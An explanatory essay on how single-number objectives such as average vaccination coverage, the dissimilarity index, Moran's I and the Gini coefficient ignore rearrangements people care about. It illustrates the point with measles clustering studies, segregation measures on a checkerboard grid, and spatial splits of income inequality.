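# Objectives that ignore rearrangements people care about

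## What it means for an objective to ignore a rearrangement

An objective is a rule that gives each possible outcome one number, so that people can judge outcomes or choose among them. Examples include an inequality index, the average error of a weather forecast, and the share of children who have had a vaccine. Reducing a whole situation to one number means discarding most of the information in it, often including how the values are arranged, which is to say who has which value, where, when, and together with what. A rearrangement changes only the arrangement and keeps the values the same. An objective ignores a rearrangement when its number stays the same. Often that is harmless, or even the purpose of the rule, but sometimes people care a good deal about what moved.

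Measles vaccination is one example. Epidemiologists measure how contagious a disease is by its basic reproduction number, R₀, the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune. Suppose that R₀ for measles is 15, the vaccine always works, and everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. If a fraction v of the population is vaccinated, only a fraction 1 − v of a sick person's contacts can catch the disease, so each case infects an average of R = R₀(1 − v) others. At 95% coverage, R is 15 × 0.05 = 0.75. Because R is below 1, outbreaks die out.

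Now suppose a city of 100,000 includes a separate community of 10,000 people who meet only one another. Vaccination coverage is 60% in the community and 98.9% in the rest of the city. That leaves 4,000 people unvaccinated in the community and 1,000 elsewhere, so the total is still 5,000 and average coverage is still 95%. But inside the community each case now infects 15 × 0.40 = 6 others, and a single imported infection can reach nearly all of the 4,000. The city has used the same number of doses but given them to different people, and a health ministry that judges by average coverage has no reason to prefer one city to the other.

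### Clusters behind good averages

Real communities are rarely so closed. Truelove, Graham and colleagues (2019) modelled the cases in between in *Characterizing the impact of spatial clustering of susceptibility for measles elimination*. They multiplied R by a clustering factor that combines two quantities at each distance: how much more likely than average an unvaccinated person's neighbours are to be unvaccinated, and how often people have contacts. With R₀ at 15, coverage at 95% and contact distances fitted to data from southern China, strong clustering raised R from 0.75 to 1.29. In their simulations, one imported case then caused an outbreak 23% of the time, compared with practically never without clustering. At 85% coverage, the same clustering made an outbreak only 1.4 times as likely. Average coverage is therefore a fair guide to outbreak risk when it is low, but a poor one when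 it is near the target.

Those levels of clustering were assumptions, but Truelove and colleagues also estimated the factor from Tanzanian survey data. Their estimate for 2010 was 1.56, which gives an R of about 1.8, compared with 1.2 from the usual formula.

A statewide vaccination rate can hide large local differences. In the 2018–19 school year, 4.54% of Michigan's kindergartners had vaccination waivers, so the state was above the 95% target by that measure. Oakland County had a large measles outbreak that same year. *Understanding the Resurgence of an Eliminated Disease* (Masters, 2021) reports a waiver rate of 7.14% for the county, rates from 0 to 23.4% across its school districts, and rates above 50% at two schools. Masters also simulated a city of 256,000 people at 95% coverage. When unvaccinated people were scattered at random, one imported case led on average to fewer than one further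 case. Over 336 clustered layouts, the average was about 3,900. When Masters averaged coverage over each quarter of the city and ran the same model again, the prediction fell to 227. Three quite different layouts became the same map after averaging. The model predicted that measles would reach between 60% and 74% of unvaccinated people using the detailed maps, but 51% using the averaged map. Because the layouts are artificial, they show how large the error can be but not how often it occurs.

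In *Measuring Multiple Dimensions and Indices of Non-Vaccination Clustering in Michigan*, Masters, Delamater and colleagues (2021) compared Michigan's school records for 2008 to 2018 at several scales and found large errors in the count of pupils at risk. In the version in Masters's dissertation, county figures missed on average 82% of the pupils whose schools had waiver rates of 10% or more. With a 5% threshold, county figures overcounted in some years, because all the pupils in a county just over the threshold are counted as at risk.

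The newest study, which Siyu Chen and Ana Bento published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, covers more than 50,000 schools in 45 states and Washington, D.C. *The hidden map of measles risk* (Bento, 2026) describes the results. Average school-level transmission potential passed 1 in 2022–23 and has since climbed to about 1.2, while county-level estimates stayed below 1 throughout. Chen and Bento then checked whether their estimates would have flagged the starting places of seven outbreaks beforehand. The school estimates ranked all seven places in the top tenth for risk, compared with three for the county estimates. Seven outbreaks is a small sample, and the data leave out homeschooled children, so the estimates of risk are probably too low.

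Bento's leading case is a less clear example than the rest. Gaines County in Texas, where the large outbreak of 2025 began, had a county estimate of R below 1. But overall coverage there was only 82%, with some schools as low as 46%, according to CIDRAP's *State, county MMR vaccination data mask wide disparities in school uptake*. At 82% coverage, the simple formula gives an R of 2.7. The low estimate must therefore come partly from the rest of Chen and Bento's model, and anyone who looked at average coverage already had a warning.

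### Swaps, recombinations and transfers

Average coverage is one of many permutation-invariant objectives. A function is permutation-invariant if moving the same values to different positions never changes its result, so f(x₁, …, xₙ) is the same for every order of the x's. The positions may be people, places or times. Zaheer and colleagues proved in *Deep Sets* (2017) that, for sets whose elements come from a countable collection, the permutation-invariant functions are exactly those of the form ρ(Σφ(x)), which transform each element separately, add the results, then transform the sum. For a total, φ and ρ both leave their inputs unchanged. Other choices of φ can preserve full information about which elements are present. The proof assigns each element its own power of ¼, so different sets always have different sums. But no φ can recover the positions, because a sum is the same in any order.

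Outcomes with the same score form a level set, and the score can't be used to choose among them. A level set can be very large. In the city of 100,000, the number of ways to pick which 5,000 people go without the vaccine has more than 8,600 digits. Average coverage is 95% in every case, whether the unvaccinated people are evenly scattered or concentrated in a single closed community.

An objective ignores the changes that stay inside its level sets. Three kinds of change matter most, and four incomes can illustrate them. Ann earns 1 in the first year and 2 in the second. Ben earns 3 and then 6. The table shows how each change affects their total, average and Gini coefficient, an index of spread that is 0 when all incomes are equal and rises as they become more unequal.

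| Change | Ann (year 1, year 2) | Ben (year 1, year 2) | Total | Average | Gini, year 1 only | Gini, two-year incomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 2 | 3, 6 | 12 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Swap | 3, 6 | 1, 2 | 12 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Recombination | 1, 6 | 3, 2 | 12 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Transfer | 2, 2 | 2, 6 | 12 | 3 | 0 | 0.17 |

In the swap, Ann and Ben exchange their whole records, and none of the figures moves.

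In the recombination they exchange only their second-year incomes, so the first-year incomes are still 1 and 3 and the second-year incomes are still 2 and 6. Each of these lists on its own is a marginal distribution. The joint distribution also records which values occur together. At the start 1 goes with 2 and 3 with 6, and afterwards 1 goes with 6 and 3 with 2. An index computed separately for each year does not change. The Gini of two-year incomes drops by two thirds, because Ann's low first-year income is now paired with the higher second-year income. Whether the Gini ignores recombination therefore depends on which incomes it is computed from. Rainfall works the same way. Two towns may each have the same record of wet and dry days in two different climates. If storms always hit both towns at once in only one of those climates, the river below them will flood more often in that climate.

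In the transfer, Ben gives Ann 1 in the first year. The total and the average ignore this, but both Ginis change. A transfer is a rearrangement only in a loose sense, because amounts of 1 and 3 become 2 and 2, but the word fits if the things that move are units of money. The measles example is both a swap between vaccinated and unvaccinated people and a transfer of coverage from one community to another.

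The table follows from what each change preserves. A swap of whole records preserves the joint distribution, and therefore the marginals and the total. A recombination preserves the marginals and the total, while a transfer generally preserves only the total. An objective that depends only on the total therefore ignores all three changes. An objective that depends only on the marginal distributions ignores swaps and recombinations but can respond to transfers. One that depends on the joint distribution ignores swaps but can respond to recombinations and transfers.

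### Blindness in the formula and blindness from the data

The formula for an average guarantees that it ignores swaps, however much data is added. A trained model can also come to ignore swaps, even if nothing in its formula requires it. Suppose a model is flexible enough to use a full map of vaccination, but its training records all come from places where unvaccinated people happened to live evenly scattered. In those records, average coverage predicts outbreaks as well as the map does. Training therefore never rewards the model for using the map, and the model may fail in a town where unvaccinated people live in clusters. The model needs different data or a different training procedure, whereas the average needs a different formula.

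In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) found a failure of this sort in image classifiers. Across several tasks and types of network, the classifiers gave the same answer despite a wide range of task-relevant changes to the images. The researchers argue that this is partly due to cross-entropy, the standard training loss, which penalises a network for giving the correct label a low probability. Once a few features suffice to label the training images, using the others does little to reduce the loss. They extended the loss to encourage the network to use all the features relevant to the label. The image changes they studied are broader than rearrangements, but the insensitivity arises in a similar way.

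Aggregating data can also remove the arrangement before any formula or model is applied. Masters's transmission model is highly sensitive to where unvaccinated people live, but it produced the same forecast for three different cities once their coverage figures had been averaged. A health department that receives only county totals can't fix this by changing its formula.

### Effects and values

Where unvaccinated people live matters because measles spreads between people who meet, and hardly anyone cares about the location for its own sake. The effect of clustering therefore depends on how far people travel. In the results of Truelove and colleagues, the same strong clustering at 95% coverage gives an R of 0.93 when contact distances come from US mobile-phone data, where people travel further, and outbreaks die out again. When an arrangement matters only through its effects, one can in principle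 replace the average with an estimate of the effect, such as R adjusted for clustering, and then check the estimate against what happens.

People value other arrangements in themselves. Many think a life that begins badly and ends well is better than one with the same years in reverse order, even if total well-being is equal. If that total already includes every effect on well-being, a better forecast of effects won't explain the preference, nor will any measurement settle whether it is right. A rough test of whether people value an arrangement in itself is to hold all the consequences fixed and ask whether anyone still objects to changing it. Income is hard to classify this way, since someone may prefer that Ann have one bad year and one good one because she can then pay her rent, because it seems unfair for one person to have both bad years, or for both reasons.

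### Wanted invariance and the two ways to fail

Many invariances are useful. *Learning to Represent and Predict Sets with Deep Neural Networks* (2021) explains that a computer must store the members of a set in some order, and permutation invariance guarantees that this arbitrary order cannot affect the result. Economists require a similar property of inequality indices, called anonymity, which means that swapping two people's incomes should not change the index. The measles example also contains a useful invariance. If a dose goes to one member of the closed community instead of another, R there is still 6, so average coverage should stay the same. But average coverage also stays the same when doses move between communities, and that is a change it should not ignore.

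An objective can fail by staying the same under a change that people care about (unwanted invariance) or by changing when something they don't care about changes (unwanted sensitivity). *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr et al., 2020) defines the same two failures for classifiers, using an imagined oracle that always knows the right label. A classifier fails if its answer stays the same when the right label changes, or changes when the right label stays the same. Reducing one failure can make the other worse. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that classifiers trained to withstand small irrelevant changes were more likely than ordinary ones to miss relevant changes.

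The same risk applies to vaccination targets. In November 2025 the director of the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO) said that 95% of people must have both doses "across all communities, without exception". Xinhua's *U.S., Mexico, Bolivia lose measles elimination status* (2026) reports that PAHO repeated the demand a year later, when the three countries lost that status. Taken literally, the demand replaces average coverage with the minimum across communities. In the worked example that minimum is 60%, so the city misses the target.

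But the minimum depends on what counts as a community. If the units are as large as counties, the closed community is again averaged in with the people around it, and if they are as small as households, one unvaccinated family brings the minimum to zero even in a town where measles could not spread. The minimum also stays the same whether two poorly covered communities are neighbours or far apart. Adding a measure of position will not necessarily help. In Masters's simulations, Moran's I, the most used measure of whether nearby places have similar values, had no clear relation to the size of the outbreak, because it does not distinguish clusters of unvaccinated people from clusters of vaccinated ones.

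## Segregation indices and the position of neighbourhoods

The usual index of residential segregation depends on who lives in each neighbourhood, but not on which neighbourhoods are next to each other. Average vaccination coverage has a similar limitation.

Researchers typically divide a city into small census areas, which the US Census Bureau calls tracts, and count the members of each group in every tract. The dissimilarity index then compares two groups, A and B:

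D = ½ Σ |aᵢ/A − bᵢ/B|

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the numbers of A and B residents in tract i, A and B are the citywide totals, and the sum runs over all tracts. A tract with 3% of the city's A residents and 3% of its B residents adds nothing to D. D is 0 if every tract has the same share of the city's A residents as of its B residents, and 1 if no tract contains members of both groups. In between, D is the share of one group that would have to move to give every tract the same mix while the other group stays put.

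Each term in the sum depends on the counts in one tract and on the two citywide totals. If all the residents of one tract change places with all the residents of another, two terms trade places in the sum and D stays the same. Yao, Wong and colleagues (2019), in *Spatial Segregation Measures*, trace the standard illustration, the "checkerboard problem", to a 1983 article by Michael White. A small version has 16 tracts of 100 people each. Eight tracts contain only A residents and eight contain only B residents, in one of two layouts:

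```
Checkerboard      Halves
A B A B           A A B B
B A B A           A A B B
A B A B           A A B B
B A B A           A A B B
```

Every tract holds an eighth of one group and none of the other, so it contributes 1/8 to the sum. In both layouts, D = ½ × 16 × 1/8 = 1. But in the checkerboard, every tract shares all its borders with tracts of the other group, while in the halves, only the tracts along the middle line border the other group, each on one side.

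Morrill (1991), in *On the Measure of Geographic Segregation*, made the same comparison on a grid of 100 cells, 25 of them entirely Black and the rest entirely white. D was at its maximum whether the Black cells formed one block, four clusters or 25 separate islands. Morrill wrote that D remains a satisfactory measure of how differently two groups are spread over the units when the question is not geographic. Suppose each tract has its own school, which takes all the tract's children and no others, and a school board wants to know how mixed its schools are. Moving a tract to the other side of the city would change nothing the board cares about. D's invariance to the position of tracts becomes unwanted when the question is about contact between neighbours.

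### Moran's I

Moran's I, which the statistician P. A. P. Moran introduced in 1950, compares each tract with its neighbours:

I = (n / w) × (Σᵢ Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ xᵢ xⱼ) / (Σᵢ xᵢ²)

Here n is the number of tracts, and xᵢ is the share of group A in tract i minus the average share over all tracts. The weight matrix W records which tracts count as neighbours, and w is the sum of all the weights. In the simplest version, Wᵢⱼ is 1 if tracts i and j share an edge and 0 otherwise. The product xᵢxⱼ is positive when two neighbours are both above average or both below it, and negative when they are on opposite sides. Moran's I is the average product over neighbouring pairs, divided by the average squared deviation over all tracts.

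On the 4×4 grid the average share is ½, so every deviation is ½ or −½, every squared deviation is ¼, and every product is ¼ or −¼. In the checkerboard, all 24 shared edges separate unlike tracts, so I = −1. In the halves, 20 edges join like tracts and 4 separate unlike ones, so I = (20 − 4)/24 = 2/3. Moran's I therefore differs between two layouts that have the same D.

Moran's I depends on the weight matrix. If tracts that touch only at a corner also count as neighbours, the grid gains 18 diagonal pairs. In the checkerboard, the two tracts in each of these pairs are alike, so I rises from −1 to −1/7. In the layout split into halves, I falls from 2/3 to about 0.52. The gap between the layouts shrinks by more than half even though no residents have moved.

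Researchers commonly judge whether a value of I is high by comparing it with the values from random arrangements. They keep the tracts' shares, assign them to positions at random, recompute I, and repeat this perhaps 999 times. The proportion of reshuffled maps that score at least as high as the real one serves as a p-value. On the 4×4 grid, one can count all 12,870 ways to place eight A tracts. Only four of them reach 2/3, namely the vertical and horizontal splits with either group on either side, so the p-value for the halves is about 0.0003. The average of I over all the reshuffled maps is −1/(n − 1), here −1/15, because for any tract, 7 of the other 15 belong to the same group and 8 do not.

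All the reshuffled maps have the same D, so the test isolates the information that D discards. But Yao and colleagues point out that reassigning whole populations at random assumes that any tract could house any number of people, which real buildings do not allow. They also doubt that a random layout is the right model of an unsegregated city. D is 0 whenever two groups have the same distribution over the tracts, even if that distribution is far from random.

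### A new blind spot

D depends on the overall size of the differences between neighbourhoods, but Moran's I does not. *Measuring Segregation via Analysis on Graphs* (Duchin, Murphy and Weighill, 2021) compares a city whose east side is 100% Hispanic and whose west side is 0% Hispanic with one where the figures are 51% and 49%. Both have the same I, because scaling every deviation from the mean by the same amount changes the numerator and denominator of I by the same factor, which cancels. On the 4×4 grid, changing the halves from 100% and 0% to 51% and 49% leaves I at 2/3 but cuts D from 1 to 0.02.

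The problem is milder in real data. For the 853 populated tracts of the city of Chicago in 2010, *Measuring clustering and segregation* reports an I of about 0.88 for Black residents and 0.83 for Latino residents. Dissimilarity (D) separates the groups more clearly, at roughly 80% and 63% of the highest values possible for populations of those sizes. More than 200 tracts were over 90% Black, while far fewer were heavily Latino. Replacing D with I would add information about position but lose most of the contrast between the two groups.

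### Merging tracts

Both indices also depend on where officials draw the boundaries. Suppose a census office publishes figures only for 2×2 blocks of tracts, so that the 16 tracts become four units. In the checkerboard, every block contains two A tracts and two B tracts, so D falls from 1 to 0. I becomes undefined, because no unit deviates from the average and the formula divides zero by zero. In the halves, every block still contains a single group, so D stays at 1. But two of the four edges between blocks now join unlike units, so I falls from 2/3 to 0, which people usually read as "no pattern".

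Geographers call this dependence the modifiable areal unit problem. It has a scale effect, which comes from the size of the units, and a zoning effect, which comes from where the boundaries run when the size stays the same. The halves show the zoning effect too. Four tracts can be grouped into a square block, a column or a row without changing the residents, their homes or the size of the units. D is 1 and I is 1/3 when the units are columns, but D is 0 when they are rows, because every row is half A and half B.

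Morrill tested the effect of zoning by sliding his grid half a cell sideways over an unchanged population. D fell from 100 to 90 for the single block, to 74 for the four clusters and to 50 for the 25 islands. D ignores the position of units, but its sensitivity to their boundaries can reveal something about the layout, because shifting the boundaries mixes the groups more when the pattern is more broken up.

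Smaller units almost always produce higher segregation scores, according to Yao and colleagues, because larger units can hide differences within them. This scale effect makes it unsafe to compare a city measured by blocks with one measured by districts.

Sometimes people care about the units themselves. Alvarez, Duchin and colleagues (2018) came to the subject through electoral districts. In *Clustering Propensity*, they explain that plaintiffs bringing a claim under the US Voting Rights Act had to show that a minority was large and geographically compact enough to form a majority in a single-member district. If the four blocks on the grid are districts, group A has a majority in two of them in the halves layout and in none in the checkerboard. Clustering limits contact between neighbours but can also secure representation, so people who agree that position matters may still disagree about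 which layout is better.

### How the map limits the score

Moran's I does not always range from −1 to 1, although many users read it as if it did. On a square grid with m tracts per side, a city with A tracts in one half and B tracts in the other scores 1 − 1/(m − 1). That is 0 for a 2×2 grid, 2/3 for a 4×4 grid and 0.99 for a 100×100 grid, although the city is just as divided each time. On the 4×4 grid, no arrangement of eight A and eight B tracts scores higher than 2/3, because at least four shared edges must separate an A tract from a B tract.

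Duchin and colleagues prove limits on Moran's I by treating the map as a graph, with a node for each tract and a link between neighbours. If neighbouring tracts have weight 1 and all other pairs have weight 0, Moran's I must lie between λₙ/d and λ₁/d, where d is the average number of neighbours and λ₁ and λₙ are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the weight matrix. These eigenvalues depend only on how the nodes connect. If all tracts have the same number of neighbours, Moran's I stays between −1 and 1. It can reach 1 only if the map falls into disconnected pieces, and −1 only if two colours are enough to colour the tracts so that neighbours always differ. Three tracts that all border one another rule out such a colouring, and most real maps contain many such trios.

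Real tracts also differ in their number of neighbours, which can push I outside the familiar range. The researchers calculated the lowest and highest values that any data could produce on three maps of Georgia:

| Units in Georgia | Number of units | Lowest possible I | Highest possible I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counties | 159 | −0.58 | 1.08 |
| Block groups | 5,533 | −0.70 | 1.15 |
| Blocks | 291,086 | −1.10 | 1.45 |

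A common remedy is to divide each tract's weights by its number of neighbours, so that they sum to 1. The user guide to ArcGIS, the dominant mapping software, stated that Moran's I then always lies between −1 and 1, but on the block map of Georgia it can reach 1.22. In an artificial network with two hubs and enough outlying nodes, Moran's I can take any value, with or without this adjustment.

On most maps, only strongly clustered patterns come close to the maximum score, so a score near the top of the range is informative about the layout. Middling scores are much less informative. Duchin and colleagues draw two maps with an I of exactly 0. One looks nearly random, and the other combines a large cluster with a patch of checkerboard. They advise calculating the attainable range for the map being studied before calling a score extreme, and they advise against presenting a higher I in one city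 as a finding that it is more segregated than another.

They also recommend a different weight matrix. The weight between two neighbouring tracts is 1 divided by the larger of their two numbers of neighbours, and each tract's weight on itself brings its total to 1. These weights describe a random walk in which residents either move to a neighbouring tract or stay where they are. In the long run, this walk spreads every group evenly. I is close to 1 if one step barely changes the map, and close to 0 if one step nearly evens it out. It always lies between −1 and 1. *Measuring Spatial Clustering via Metropolis-Hastings Diffusion Distance* (2026) bases another clustering measure on this kind of diffusion.

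The recommended weights gave scores that correlated strongly with the standard ones in tract data on Black and Hispanic residents in all fifty states. The largest gaps were in states such as North Dakota, where Minot Air Force Base forms a tract with a single neighbour and a much larger Black share than its surroundings. The new weights guarantee the score's range without changing most results. They do not solve the problem of the 51/49 city, because the formula still divides by the variation. Duchin and colleagues suggest developing scores without the denominator to address this.

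### Counting the neighbours

Other repairs adjust D for position. Morrill subtracted from D the average difference in group share between neighbouring tracts, because he reasoned that a boundary between unlike tracts is an opportunity for contact. In the checkerboard, every boundary separates 100% from 0%, so the adjusted index is 1 − 1 = 0. In the halves, only 4 of the 24 boundaries do, so the index is 1 − 4/24 = 0.83. Morrill's own three layouts all had a D of 100, and their adjusted scores were 94, 83 and 48. For Indianapolis, the correction lowered D from 74 to 62.

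Morrill's correction gives a checkerboard a score of zero, which seems too low when nobody shares a tract with the other group. It also treats all boundaries alike. In 1993 the geographer David Wong proposed two refinements, one that gives longer shared boundaries more weight and one that also considers how compact the neighbouring tracts are.

Wong later took another approach, which *Spatializing Segregation Measures* (Oka and Wong, 2015) explains. It replaces each tract's population with the combined population of the tract and its neighbours before computing D. D is then 0.75 for the halves and 0.5 for the checkerboard. The checkerboard does not fall to zero because an all-A tract in the interior has four all-B neighbours, so its combined population is four-fifths B. The method no longer treats each tract as isolated, but it gives people in neighbouring tracts the same weight as people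 in the tract itself.

Sean Reardon and David O'Sullivan addressed this in 2004 with indices that assign every point in the city a local environment, which is the mix of people around it, with nearer people given more weight. One index compares these local mixes much as D compares tracts. Another uses entropy, which is 0 where only one group is present and highest where the groups are equally common. This second index equals 1 minus the ratio of average local entropy to the entropy of the whole city. It is 0 if every local environment has the city's mix and 1 if every local environment contains only one group.

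These indices are defined by where people are located, so their definitions do not use tract boundaries. When only tract totals are available, analysts assume that people are spread evenly within each tract, an approximation that improves as the tracts get smaller. Sadahiro and Hong (2013), in *Decomposition approach to the measurement of spatial segregation*, welcome this answer to the areal unit problem but object that Reardon and O'Sullivan did not fully establish the range of their measures, which makes it hard to compare patterns. Sadahiro and Hong's own point-based measures have a related difficulty, since the simplest version gives a coarse checkerboard and a fine one the same score. Weights that decline with distance can separate the two, but the analyst must then choose a rate of decline instead of a boundary, and the result depends heavily on that rate.

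The choice matters because it implies an assumption about contact. Morrill's preferred index estimates what share of a minority's contacts are with its own members, assuming contact falls with the square of distance. It gives 94, 83 and 60 for his three layouts and 55 for Indianapolis. If people are half as likely to interact across racial lines as within them, the Indianapolis figure rises to 71, but a map of homes cannot show how likely such interaction is. As Yao and colleagues note, spatial indices measure the potential for interaction, while actual contact also depends on street layout, language and work, among other things.

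Alvarez and colleagues' HalfEdge score treats each person as linked to everyone in their own tract and in adjoining ones. It averages the probability that a neighbour of an A resident is also from A with the same probability for B. An even mix always scores ½, and a city with two large, separate clusters scores close to 1. The checkerboard scores 0.25 because a resident's neighbours are mostly from the other group.

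The table applies these measures to the 4×4 grid, before and after merging the tracts into 2×2 blocks.

| Measure | Checkerboard, 16 tracts | Halves, 16 tracts | Checkerboard, 4 blocks | Halves, 4 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Moran's I | −1 | 0.67 | undefined | 0 |
| Morrill's adjusted D | 0 | 0.83 | 0 | 0.50 |
| D with neighbours' populations | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.33 |
| HalfEdge | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

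With 16 tracts, all four structure-sensitive measures score the halves higher than the checkerboard, as their designers intended. When the tracts merge, only D keeps its value for the halves, because it doesn't depend on which blocks are adjacent. Adding position to an index solves the checkerboard problem but also lets the choice of units affect the score in another way.

### How much position matters in real cities

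Because real cities are not checkerboards, the practical effect of these corrections has to be measured. In tract data for the St. Louis and Chicago areas from 2005 to 2009, Oka and Wong calculated each tract's contribution to D with and without its neighbours' populations. The two versions correlated at 0.76 in St. Louis and 0.73 in Chicago. Counting the neighbours produced smoother maps and lower measured segregation, and changed which tracts stood out.

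Alvarez and colleagues ranked 100 metropolitan areas by each measure of the separation of white residents from everyone else. For 2010, the ranking by D agreed almost perfectly with the ranking by a segregation version of the Gini coefficient, which also ignores position (R² = 0.98, where 1 is perfect agreement), but much less with the ranking by Moran's I (R² = 0.41). Rochester, New York, and New Orleans had nearly the same D, at 0.54 and 0.55, but I was 0.73 in Rochester and 0.36 in New Orleans. In the Chicago metropolitan area, D fell from 0.67 in 1990 to 0.56 in 2010, while I rose from 0.51 to 0.56.

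D's insensitivity to position does not explain all of this disagreement. The metropolitan areas have different maps, and the tract boundaries changed between censuses, so these comparisons of I are the kind that Duchin and colleagues warn against. HalfEdge also accounts for position, yet its ranking was closer to D's (R² = 0.78) than to I's (0.48). It gave Rochester and New Orleans nearly equal scores, 0.62 and 0.61, and, like D, it fell in Chicago.

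A cleaner test in the same study kept the HalfEdge formula and removed only the links between tracts. This changed the rankings visibly but modestly, so the checkerboard problem seems to be a moderate source of error when comparing American metropolitan areas by tract. That is plausible, because tracts are large enough to contain most of a resident's near neighbours, and groups in these cities tend to live in clusters that span many tracts. HalfEdge has its own flaw in that it partly reflects how large the minority is. It tended to give the whitest areas scores near ½, the lowest of any area.

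### Measuring at several scales

Recent work reports how segregation varies with scale. *A comparative, multiscalar, and multidimensional study of residential segregation* (2026) examines where non-Western migrants live in seven European capitals. It begins with cells of 100 by 100 metres and widens the neighbourhood around each cell in steps of 100 metres, up to a radius of 10 kilometres. This gives a curve of 101 values for each dimension of segregation in each city. Two cities with the same score at one scale can differ at others, as the checkerboard and the halves do. The data may understate or overstate minority shares at the smallest scales, so results there need careful interpretation.

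When small units are merged into larger ones, *Measuring Diversity and Segregation with Convex Functions* (2026) splits total segregation exactly into a part between the larger units and a part within them. If segregation on the 4×4 grid is measured by how much a person's tract reveals about their group, the total is one bit in both layouts, because a person's tract determines their group. After the tracts are merged into 2×2 blocks, the whole bit lies between blocks in the halves layout and within blocks in the checkerboard. The split therefore depends on the position of tracts, although the total, like D, does not.

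The same work describes a way to choose the larger units. An algorithm repeatedly merges the two adjacent units, or groups of units, whose merger loses the least between-unit segregation. In the city divided into halves, it can merge tracts until only the two halves remain without losing any segregation. In the checkerboard, the first merger joins an A tract to a B tract and loses an eighth of the total. Duchin and colleagues propose a related use for Moran's I. If I is negative for a set of districts, neighbouring districts tend to differ, which suggests that their boundaries follow the demographic ones. *Multiscalarity in Socio-Spatial Segregation* (2025) also takes an information-theoretic approach to segregation at many scales.

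The severity of the areal unit problem depends on whether one wants a figure for the whole city or for a particular address. In *The MAUP Effect*, Wildfang (2025) measured the segregation of German and foreign residents in Hamburg under ten spatial divisions, including grids of various sizes, postcode areas and districts. A version of D adjusted for position averaged 0.16 in Hamburg and 0.12 in Munich, with standard deviations across the divisions of 0.015 and 0.013. The citywide figures thus typically varied by about a tenth of their average.

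Local figures were far less stable. Wildfang placed 10,000 fictional households at random in the inhabited parts of Hamburg and calculated whether the share of foreigners around each was above or below the city's average. For 38% of the households, the answer changed depending on how the city was divided. Wildfang had expected more consistent local results in Munich, which is less segregated, but the figure there was 40%. A stable index for the whole city therefore does not guarantee a reliable map of its neighbourhoods.

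Wildfang concludes that no technical correction can determine the right unit, and that researchers should derive it from the mechanism they want to study. For the effects of segregation on schoolchildren, the unit could be the school's catchment area. For social contact, it could be the places where people spend their days, which may be far from their census tract.

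## Income inequality indices and who holds which income

The dissimilarity index at least depends on who shares a tract with whom. The usual indices of income inequality depend on even less. They take a list of incomes and ignore where the recipients live, which groups they belong to and what they earned before. The best known of them, the Gini coefficient, compares each income with every other:

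G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

n is the number of people, xᵢ is the income of person i, and x̄ is the mean income. The double sum divided by n² is the average gap between two incomes picked at random, so G is half that gap divided by the mean.

Suppose six people have monthly incomes of 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 and 7 thousand dollars. The income gaps within the 15 pairs of people add up to 44. The double sum in the Gini coefficient counts each pair twice, which makes 88. The mean income is 4, so the Gini coefficient is G = 88 / (2 × 36 × 4) = 0.306. There are 720 ways to assign the six incomes to the six people, and G is 0.306 for all of them.

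Economists want inequality indices to ignore who holds which income. Andreoli and Peluso (2017), in *So close yet so unequal*, list four properties that most of the literature expects of a relative inequality index. It should not change if every person is replaced by several copies, or if all incomes are converted to another currency. A transfer from a richer to a poorer person should never raise it. It should also satisfy anonymity, which means that it stays the same when people exchange incomes.

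### The argument for anonymity

The case for anonymity rests on three premises: an inequality index should give every person's interests the same weight, a person's name is no reason to favour them, and income captures everything about a person's situation that is relevant to the comparison. If all three are true, then when a nurse and a shopkeeper exchange incomes, the same situations exist under different names, and an impartial judge has no reason to prefer either distribution.

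Few people would give up impartiality or want an inequality index to depend on people's names. An index that gave special weight to the income of a minister's relatives would be useless as a public standard. Anonymity also lets a statistical office compare two years using surveys of different people.

The premise about income is much weaker. Andreoli and Peluso remark that anonymity would cause no trouble for spatial inequality if people exchanged their locations along with their incomes. They would then be swapping whole records, and impartiality alone makes such a swap irrelevant. But anonymity also covers cases where people exchange incomes while keeping their homes, ethnic groups and pasts. This recombination changes the joint distribution of income and those other attributes, and only the premise that nothing except income matters makes it irrelevant.

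A defender of anonymity can reply that the analyst should adjust incomes first. Andreoli and Peluso do this when they divide household incomes by the square root of average household size, because a large family needs more money than a single person. Similar corrections can allow for local prices or the cost of a disability. This is a good reply when the missing fact affects how well off an individual is. It is less convincing when people object to a pattern across individuals, such as one ethnic group holding all the low incomes. Someone who believes only individual well-being matters will say there is nothing left to object to once the analyst has counted every effect on each person. Others will disagree, and correcting the income data cannot settle that dispute.

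### Rearranging incomes over places

Suppose the six people live in a row of houses. Their incomes run 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7 on a sorted street and 3, 6, 1, 7, 2, 5 on a mixed street. The Gini coefficient is 0.306 for both.

In 2013 Sergio Rey and Richard Smith proposed splitting the double sum in the Gini into income gaps between neighbours and gaps between everyone else. Five of the 15 pairs live next door to each other. On the sorted street, the gaps between neighbours average 1.2 and the other ten average 3.8. On the mixed street, the averages are 4.4 and 2.2. The two parts add up to 44 however the incomes are arranged, so the split describes how the same inequality is distributed in space.

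Rey and Smith apply the same reshuffling test used for Moran's I. Of the 720 possible orders, only the sorted street and its mirror image put this much of the total gap between non-neighbours, so the p-value is 2/720, about 0.003.

PySAL's *Gini-Based Measures of Spatial Inequality and Polarization*, a guide to a free spatial analysis library, applies the split to output per person in the 32 Mexican states. In 1940 the Gini was 0.354, so the average gap between two states was 71% of the mean. The average gap was 1.52 times as large between states that did not share a border as between states that did. None of 99 reshuffled maps had a ratio that high, and the ratio was 0.92 on one reshuffled map that the guide examines more closely.

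The ratio of averages is more informative than the raw split because non-neighbours would account for most of the total gap on almost any map. PySAL's figures imply that only about one pair of states in seven shares a border. The ratio also depends on how neighbours are defined, and it falls to 1.29 when the guide divides the states into five regions and counts those in the same region as neighbours.

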